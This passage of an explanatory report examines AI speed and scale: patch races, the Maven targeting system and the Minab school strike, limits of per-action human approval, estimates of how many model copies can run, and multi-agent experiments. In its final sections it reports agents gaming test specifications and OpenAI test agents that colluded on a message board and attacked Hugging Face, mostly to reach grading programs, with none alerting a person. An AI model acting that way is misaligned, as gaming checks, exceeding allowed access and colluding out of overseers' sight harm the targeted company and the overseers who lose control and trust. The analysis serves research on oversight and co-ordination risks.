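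*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies kept quiet to protect websites in the meantime, because AI models can quickly turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack. The October 17 attempt came before the public leak, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Chainguard's early release then gave anyone who was watching about six hours to compare the fixed files with the old ones.

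A patch doesn't protect a server until somebody installs it. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That week, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the ratings firm Moody's that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

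Some operators disconnected their systems to gain time. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the EU's computer emergency team advised organizations that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their applications from public networks. Dutch and Finnish government bodies took websites offline, according to *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). Disconnecting works much like a trading halt, except that each operator has to do it separately and visitors lose the service.

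It is unclear how close the race was. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity by attackers soon after the patches came out. But Popular AI notes that operators took many sites down as a precaution, so the downtime doesn't show that attackers had broken in. Tredger cites a figure from Check Point, which sells security products, that 10% of organizations had been "affected", but this probably includes failed attempts. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Even if few attacks succeeded, that wouldn't settle the question, because a successful defence and a false alarm would look much the same from outside. The danger was real, though, because researchers had shown working attacks on WordPress and two other widely used website systems.

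Quick repairs did not become routine after the October emergency. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the patches. Nearly four weeks later, PHP's developers were still preparing the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

### Maven and the school in Minab

In war, people may have no chance to repair the damage. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Press reports credit Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If checking each target properly took ten minutes, seven people on duty around the clock could check them all. If it took an hour, 42 could. A large military can find that many people, so the pace alone didn't make careful checking impossible, but somebody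 had to plan and staff the checks.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

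People still disagree about the role of AI in the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October.

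These accounts may be more compatible than they seem. An old record could have listed the site as military, the software could have passed the error on, and a person could have approved the result. It is harder to say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Even five extra minutes might have saved the school if someone had used them to find a recent image, but studying the same old image for another hour would not have helped.

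US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Here AI speeds up oversight, which is sensible because software can quickly flag a target whose latest photograph is years old. This verification will help much less if it relies on the same records as the system it checks.

### Why a human approving each action may not restore control

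If Petraeus is right, a person had the power to stop the Minab strike and approved it. Such approvals are difficult partly because an AI agent can propose actions faster than people can review them. If an agent proposes 40 actions an hour and a proper review takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle only six of them. The operator can make the agent wait, hire six more reviewers, or cut each review to 90 seconds. An operator who bought the system for its speed will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

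More time helps only if the reviewer has an independent source to check the proposal against. If the database wrongly lists a building as a barracks and the AI's summary repeats it, nothing on the screen will reveal the error. Reviewers also get used to agreeing. When 99 proposals out of 100 are fine, it is hard to stay alert for the one that isn't. Some harm comes only from a combination of actions. An agent might ask for 200 small changes to access permissions, each reasonable on its own, that together give it control of the whole network.

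Approval can still work if the agent must wait for an answer and silence counts as a refusal, but the agent then runs at the reviewer's pace. Operators can keep much of the speed by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. An agent could read files and test code freely but wait for a person's approval before deleting records, sending money or firing a weapon. The operator could check a sample of its other actions afterwards.

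Limiting how fast a program can act can help even if no one reviews its actions. In the earlier example, the infection doubled every hour and grew from one computer to 512 in nine hours. If the network had allowed the program to reach only ten new computers an hour in total, it would have infected at most 90 more in that time.

Delays are harder to maintain when rivals can ignore them. An army that waits an hour before every strike may lose to one that doesn't, and an attacker won't respect a voluntary pause. But some decisions in a campaign are less urgent than others. A school stays in one place, so if planners had the Minab site on a list before the war, they could have compared it with a recent photograph then, without delaying any strikes.

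## How many copies can run and what they add up to

A reviewer who can check six actions an hour falls behind if 40 are proposed in an hour, whether they come from one fast agent or one each from 40 ordinary agents. Adding copies is also easier than speeding one up, since an operator who adds chips can start more copies but may not be able to make any single copy faster. Hardware limits how many copies can run, but what they achieve together depends much more on the job.

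### Why training leaves room for so many copies

During training, a developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts its weights. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Running the finished model takes only the two for prediction, so training on 20 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 60 trillion.

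A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year. The arithmetic operations used in training would be enough to run about 38,000 such copies for a year. The real number would be lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. But the developer usually still has the chips when training ends, so a company that can train a leading model can also run thousands of copies of it.

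### Karnofsky's several hundred million

The best-known count comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. It took its figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky imagined such an AI arriving around 2036, after training that took 10^30 operations. Running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second, so the operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

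Whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit the system arriving early. Cotra's central figures would have produced more copies, but later.

Nobody had a human-level AI to measure in 2022, so the count of copies depended on a guess about how much computation it would take to train one compared with running it. Developers have since put more computation into long reasoning when a model is used. Each copy therefore needs more computing power, so the computing power used for a given training run can run fewer copies.

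### Counting workers by their tokens

With real products, it is possible to count from tokens instead:

worker-equivalents = tokens the hardware can produce per day / tokens one worker-equivalent needs per day

A worker-equivalent is enough AI to do what one person does in a working day. One running copy may amount to several worker-equivalents if it writes quickly and runs around the clock, or to less than one if it reasons at great length.

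In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, applied this method to OpenAI and GPT-5. It first estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s for running models (the H100 is an Nvidia chip, the usual unit of AI computing power). At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, those chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI then made a second estimate from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at around 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for business customers, came to about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

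The number of tokens a worker needs is harder to estimate. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought, so Epoch AI also used tests by METR, which measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

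Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with GPT-5, because jobs often include a few tasks that the model can't do at all, no matter how many copies run.

Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million copies with the older method of dividing the computing power of OpenAI's chips by that of a brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the older method gives only about 100,000 copies. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

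Working hours account for a factor of three in the gap, because the brain method counts 24 hours of brain activity, including sleep, while the token method counts an eight-hour day. The rest comes from the amount of computation. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-5 used about 1.4 × 10^18 operations for a day's work, and a brain is assumed to perform 20 times as many in eight hours. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so the token method is better for any task that a model can already do.

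### What the 2026 data add

Epoch AI's median works out at about 15 worker-equivalents per H100, and its newer chip data can be used to update the count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing power that year about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate converts the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity OpenAI disclosed into chips, using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, so the estimate seems fairly solid.

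Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The right-hand column below multiplies each figure by the 2025 ratio. Epoch AI did not make this extrapolation, which carries all the uncertainty of the original estimate.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Worker-equivalents |
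|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, running models, October 2025 estimate | 480,000 | 7 million |
| OpenAI, half of its total at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| OpenAI, total at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 25 million |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI | 6.1 million | 89 million |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide | 16 million | 230 million |

By this estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have supported somewhat fewer workers than Karnofsky imagined one developer running. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, the company alone could now run about 100 million worker-equivalents at GPT-5's rate. Newer models can do many more kinds of work, but they may write more tokens per task, which would lower the count.

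### Chips, power and paying users

The supply of chips limits how fast AI companies as a group can add computing power. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of it at the end of that year, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, but not for long. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a fifth of the total quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, quadrupling every year would mean more than doubling investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

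Electricity limits the total in a similar way, but each worker-equivalent needs little. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million average American homes. Dividing that power among 25 million worker-equivalents gives each about 75 watts, close to what a human body uses at rest. A million worker-equivalents would need about 75 megawatts and 70,000 H100s. That is less than a quarter of Colossus 1, a data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI in 2026.

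Most of these chips are also already in use. If OpenAI moved the half that serves users to another project, it would lose revenue and around a billion people would lose access to ChatGPT. Outsiders who want to run many copies have to pay the market price, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. A government in an emergency could override these constraints. So could an AI that had taken control of a company's data centres, although customers would notice the disruption almost at once.

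### Many tries at one problem

The simplest way to use a large number of copies is to give them all the same problem. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, each copy's chance of success, is 0.1%, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds. If p is zero, even a million copies will all fail.

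Real collections of problems probably include some that repeated tries can solve and some that they can't. Suppose the chance of success per try, p, is 0.2% for half the problems and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but as tries accumulate, the share of problems solved soon falls below what it would be if every problem had a 0.1% chance.

| Number of tries | Solved if p = 0.1% for every problem | Solved if p = 0.2% for half and zero for half |
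|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

No number of tries solves more than half of the mixed collection. A tester could hardly tell the two collections apart with ten tries, or even 100, so it is risky to predict what a huge fleet could do from an experiment with a few copies. The prediction could be too high or too low. For example, a tester who sees ten failures might conclude that a task is impossible when 10,000 copies would manage it easily.

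Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model. A phrase that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of the others, so 1,000 tries may be worth only a handful of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for estimating, from a small trial, how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. If the formula's parameter β is near zero, a growing team soon reaches a hard ceiling, but if β is positive, further agents still add something.

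### Why repeated tries need a checker

If 1,000 copies each try a problem, someone has to find the right answer. This is easy for a combination lock, because the right combination opens it, but it may take years to learn whether a business plan works. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when a problem is so hard that only one copy in 1,000 gets it right.

When success is rare, even a good checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If 1,000 copies try a problem with p = 0.1%, it will accept on average one correct answer and about ten incorrect ones. It would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 incorrect answers for an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong. An operator who runs more copies to make up for a lower success rate therefore needs a more accurate checker.

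Mathematics has an unusually accurate checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write a program along with a Lean proof that it met its specification. Sixteen independent copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 32 turns each to respond to Lean's error messages, solved 74% of the tasks in a benchmark called Verina. Splitting each proof into parts for different agents, with up to 128 agents and eight turns each, solved 67% with the same model, despite allowing twice as many turns in total. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse when the proofs were split, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better.

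Lean can confirm only that a program meets its specification, and the specification does not always capture what its author wanted. In some Verina tasks, the specification already contained a formula for the answer, and an agent could pass by copying it. Gloeckle and colleagues had to add rules against this and use another language model to enforce them. A million copies searching for anything that passes a test will find such gaps much more often than one copy.

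### What experiments on team size have found

Copies can also divide a job between them, which brings the problems of human organizations. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose relationships must be maintained, so a team of eight has 28 and a team of 1,024 has over 500,000. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

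Some experiments with AI have found something similar. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents discuss exam questions in turn for three rounds, after which one agent gave the answer. For larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. On one abstract algebra test, a model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the shorter discussions with filler to make them all equally long, which suggests that text length did not cause the decline.

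But each subject had only 17 questions, each run three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The models were also from 2024. Another model's fall of 27 percentage points on logical reasoning is harder to dismiss. But having every agent read everything the others have written is close to the worst arrangement for a large team. As Li and colleagues note, a 2025 study by Chen Qian and colleagues passed information only between neighbouring agents in a network, and performance rose and then levelled off as teams grew to hundreds or thousands of agents.

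Other studies' measures make the effect of team size hard to judge. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Token use doesn't show whether a bigger team builds a better application. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no significant change in quality between 64 and 256 agents, though about 45% of the 256 agents sat idle. Quality was already above 0.95 out of 1 with 64 agents, so adding more could barely improve it.

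#### Better shared records

Large teams fail partly because their members work from outdated information. For example, one agent may write code that calls a function while another changes how the function works. Each piece looks fine on its own, but the program breaks when they are combined. Software teams often give each worker a separate copy of the project and merge the results at the end, when such conflicts are hardest to repair.

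*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests STORM, a system that keeps all the agents in one shared workspace. STORM records which version of each file an agent has read. If any of those files has changed by the time the agent tries to save its work, STORM rejects the save and gives the agent the new version. On a benchmark of 16 Python libraries that agents must rebuild, the average score rose from 71% to 83% to 87% as the maximum team size increased from two to four to eight engineer agents. The cost rose from $199 to $292 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

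With four engineers, the same model scored 82.5% under STORM, 63.8% with separate workspaces and 66.4% when a single agent did everything. So the team outperformed a single agent only when it had better records. With two other models, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent did but had a lower average score per library, so the result depends somewhat on the model and the measure. The experiment used at most eight engineers, so it is unclear whether gains would continue in a large organization.

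#### Which jobs benefit from more agents

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents with a single agent on all 200 tasks in a benchmark called ProgramBench. In each task, agents receive a working program without its source code and must write one that behaves the same way. The teams did better than the single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer to finish.

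The researchers then gave a Sol agent two to 16 workers running Luna, a cheaper and weaker model. When the workers explored the original program before anyone wrote code, the gain over Sol alone grew from 3.2% with two workers to 7.1% with 16. When they wrote or tested code, using more than four workers brought no further gain. Extra coders leave the leader with more pieces to fit together, while extra explorers can each discover something different about the program. On a different benchmark that supplied the program's outline in advance, writing code was the best use of extra workers.

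Teams can also work without a leader. In Zhan, Song and colleagues' *Agensh* (2026), each agent looks at what the others are doing, claims a piece of work, checks it and merges it into a shared project. Zhan and colleagues gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours for each of ProgramBench's five hardest tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of the tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the share was 33.9% with one agent and 55.1% with 1,024.

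On pandoc, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Every team had the same amount of time, so the larger teams could use far more computation in total. A single agent might have done just as well with enough time.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by training a model to work as an organization in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the organization scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. Across a range of benchmarks, however, a single agent that thought for longer, using the same total number of tokens, recovered about four fifths of the organization's advantage. The organization's main benefit was that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time, which suggests that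 a team helps mostly by fitting more thinking into a limited time.

The same organizational structure lowered the scores of two other models without this training on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. Working in a team is partly a skill that better training can improve. Experiments with current models may therefore underestimate what later copies could do together, but the improvement would not come only from running more copies. These experiments also gave every agent the same task, so they don't show whether copies would share goals outside such a setting.

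### Large searches in mathematics and biology

The most impressive use of many agents at once so far has been on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents found the proof around 88 hours after the first ones started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, which one agent would have needed a century to write at the average agent's pace. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

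OpenAI used an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and replaced it with a further trained version partway through, so we can't attribute the proof to the number of agents alone. OpenAI's researchers also gave the agents the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Even 10,000 agents might have failed without that strategy, but the agents still had to do what nobody else had managed, and Lean made it possible to trust the result.

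It is less clear whether the agents also benefited from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems with help from various AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work. OpenAI says that neither saw any of it before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. This matters for more than credit, because agents that start from someone else's idea may only speed up a search after a person has done the hardest step.

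It is also unclear how much the agents found by themselves. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If someone told the agents where to look, then a person had already done the hardest step, and running many agents only sped up the rest of the search.

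### Can numbers replace skill?

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a mind of higher quality could solve problems that are, in practice, beyond the direct reach of minds that are merely fast or numerous. In the formula for repeated tries, these are problems for which p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is zero or too small for any realistic number of copies to make up for. Even with a perfect checker, matching an expert who solves half of a set of problems on the first try takes 693 copies if p is 0.1%, and about 69,000 if p is 0.001%.

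The experiments on coding support Bostrom to some extent. OpenAI sells three versions of GPT-5.6, which from strongest to weakest are Sol, Terra and Luna. Samway and colleagues found that a Terra agent leading a team of Luna workers scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. With Luna workers throughout, replacing a Luna leader with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. Giving Sol 16 Luna explorers added only 7.1%. Improving the leader therefore raised the score more than enlarging the team did, at least for teams of this size.

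Voting can also waste the skill a group has. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, by voting on each move. Kasparov won, but the crowd played far better than its average member could have, largely because a few strong players published analysis that many voters followed.

The best argument that the number of copies matters is that a problem too hard to solve in one attempt may consist of manageable steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a copy has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is one in ten billion. But if the copies can check each step before moving on, they need about ten tries per step, or about 100 in all. Ordinary scientists have solved many problems this way that none of them could have solved in one attempt.

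This works only if somebody can find the steps and check each one separately, and finding them may be the part that takes skill. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy gave OpenAI's agents a route that most specialists had not considered. So Bostrom is probably right that some problems need quality, but it is very hard to say in advance which ones. A problem may look impossible for ordinary minds only because nobody has broken it down yet.

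Many harmful projects can succeed without a brilliant idea. A fraudster who sends a million personal messages, each with a 0.1% chance of success, can expect 1,000 victims and needs no separate checker, because the victims' payments show which messages worked. Many attempts also help in finding software flaws, since an attacker can try thousands of ideas in private and discard the failures. Defenders can search the same way before they release a program. Many attempts help less with a biological weapon, because a wrong design may look as good as a right one until somebody tests it, and the tests are slow.

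Failed attempts can also alert the target. If each attempt to break into a live network has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that 1,000 attempts all go unnoticed is about 0.004%. Copies that make the same attempt on the same target mostly give its owner more chances to respond, so a large fleet is much more dangerous if it can practise in private and then act once.

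## Whether copies would act together

For a fleet of copies to practise in private and then strike once, every copy must keep the practice secret and all of them must act together. Identical weights make this easier but don't guarantee it.

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of one model to check payments. The copies might all accept the same forged invoice because they share a weakness. This is correlated error, and it needs no communication. If the bank gives them a fraud to investigate, they might divide up the work, which is co-ordination on a task. Or they might jointly hide evidence from the bank so that it won't replace them, which would require a shared aim that sets them against people. Shared mistakes or good teamwork alone wouldn't show that the copies have such an aim.

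### Failing together

If 1,000 copies each accept 1% of forged invoices and their errors are independent, about ten will accept any given forgery. If they all make the same errors, the average is still ten, but every copy accepts the same one forgery in 100 and rejects the rest. A criminal who finds a forgery that works can then reuse it against all the copies.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Let n be the number of copies, p the error rate, and ρ the correlation between any two copies' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then:

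standard deviation of the number fooled = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For the bank, the number of copies fooled varies by about 3 if ρ is 0, 32 if ρ is 0.1, and 99 if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes this variation ten times as large, and running more copies does little to average it out.

Using one copy to check another has the same problem. A checker that independently misses 5% of errors reduces undetected errors from 1% to 0.05%, but one with the same blind spots as the first copy catches nothing. Models from other companies may help less than hoped because, as Amodei points out, the industry shares training techniques that "may fail in a correlated way". This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result.

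Correlation also has advantages. Testing one copy reveals a lot about the others, and a single repair to the weights fixes all of them. The danger is greatest in situations nobody has tested. A shared error could do terrible damage if the same model ran many power grids, but it wouldn't adapt to people's responses as a hostile group would.

### Why copies might be unusually united

Sotala starts from the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups of people often fail to co-operate even when they want the same thing. Suppose 1,000 agents each have their own task. One of them could run an experiment that lowers its own chance of success by 20 percentage points but raises everyone else's by one point. The group would complete nearly ten more tasks on average. An agent that cares only about its own task will still refuse and hope another agent volunteers, while one that cares equally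 about every task will run the experiment.

People have their own interests partly because evolution favoured those who looked after themselves. Sotala argues that designers could build minds without self-interest, and that identical minds with the same goals could then co-operate perfectly, without cheating or the need for policing. Copies should also misunderstand each other less than people do, because they interpret words the same way.

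The argument that copies would co-operate perfectly depends on how easily designers can understand and modify minds. Sotala concedes that copies of human minds might co-operate no better than people do now. Today's language models learn from human writing, and developers can't reliably choose the models' aims, so perfect co-operation is far from guaranteed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that there would be three or four different AIs running in a million copies each, instead of a million different AIs. If they were superintelligent, he said, the values of at most about ten minds would decide almost everything.

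If training leaves a flaw in a model's values, every copy starts with that flaw, which is a good reason not to treat a million copies like a million independent voters. But copies with the same values don't always work towards the same result. Two copies that both value doing their assigned job well could represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, each arguing as hard as it could.

### What could divide them

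Copies of a model could share an aim and still compete if the aim refers to the individual who has it. Two chess players who both want to win are opponents for this reason. Copies that each aim to finish "my task" could similarly compete for the same computer chips, while copies that all want a particular company to succeed would not have this conflict. The kind of aim a model acquires probably depends on its training. Developers have trained game-playing AIs against each other, but they could also reward a group for its joint result.

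Different instructions and experiences can also keep copies from acting together. A copy that has spent a week working with the bank's auditors may know that a plan is illegal, while another has read only messages recommending it. Models from rival developers have even less in common. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, host Dwarkesh Patel argues that having many independent models would make it more likely that one would expose a conspiracy. His guest, Ajeya Cotra of METR, doubts that openly available models could keep the leading ones in check, because the open models will be so much weaker.

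A secret shared by many agents should be harder to keep if each agent decides independently whether to tell than if they all decide alike. If 1,200 agents are plotting and each independently has a 0.5% chance of telling a person, the chance that none of them tells is about 0.2%. If they all make the same decision because they have the same weights and face the same situation, that chance could be as high as 99.5%.

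### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many began exchanging messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

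OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI begins launching the agents |
| 8 | An agent stuck on its task starts the main message board late in the evening; 53 agents post within three hours |
| 9 | Large joint projects form, with one agent assigning work to many others |
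| 10 | An agent finds working login details for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents switch to attacking Hugging Face |
| 12 | Many agents, including the attack's main organizers, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

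Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. This probably overstates how willing an average copy would be to join, because agents typically found the board while looking for a way to cheat. We don't know what the tens of thousands of agents that never found it would have done.

#### How they divided the work

One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work from it, sometimes through intermediaries. During the attack, agents specialized in different parts of the job. They appointed owners for shared resources and could veto a risky plan or ask others to wait. They often understood messages that seemed to contain far too little context, which fits Sotala's prediction about communication between copies.

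The organization had failures. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to wait, found that its files had been changed since then, and suspected a reckless or hostile agent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Even so, the investigators think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. The group had not achieved its main goal by July 13.

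#### Risking their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its own task. Several agents volunteered, and some of their runs ended early as a result. In Olson's terms, many of them had almost nothing to lose by volunteering, because they had nearly used up their computing budgets or believed they would fail anyway.

A few cases are harder to explain this way. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure from the others, although it too reasoned that its chances might already be near zero. But the agent that had invented one kind of experiment withdrew when its turn came, because it judged the risk to its task too great. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the altruism was "not absolute". The investigators didn't notice the free-riding that Olson would expect of selfish agents.

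#### One refusal and no reports

At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulation, and the agent that proposed the plan obeyed. So copies could sometimes restrain each other. But many other agents joined the attack even though they noted that it was outside their task.

None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. If the agents had decided independently, zero reports would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. But they had similar weights, faced similar problems and read the same messages, so the lack of reports reflects far fewer than 1,200 independent decisions. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to reach a person, and some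 raised their concerns on the message board instead. Clear instructions and an easy way to contact staff might therefore change many copies' behaviour at once, though the investigators couldn't test this because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved.

The agents didn't need identical weights to co-operate. About 95% of those involved ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show how a rival developer's model would have behaved.

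The investigation also faced a risk of correlated error. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

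### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the results in detail.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
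| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

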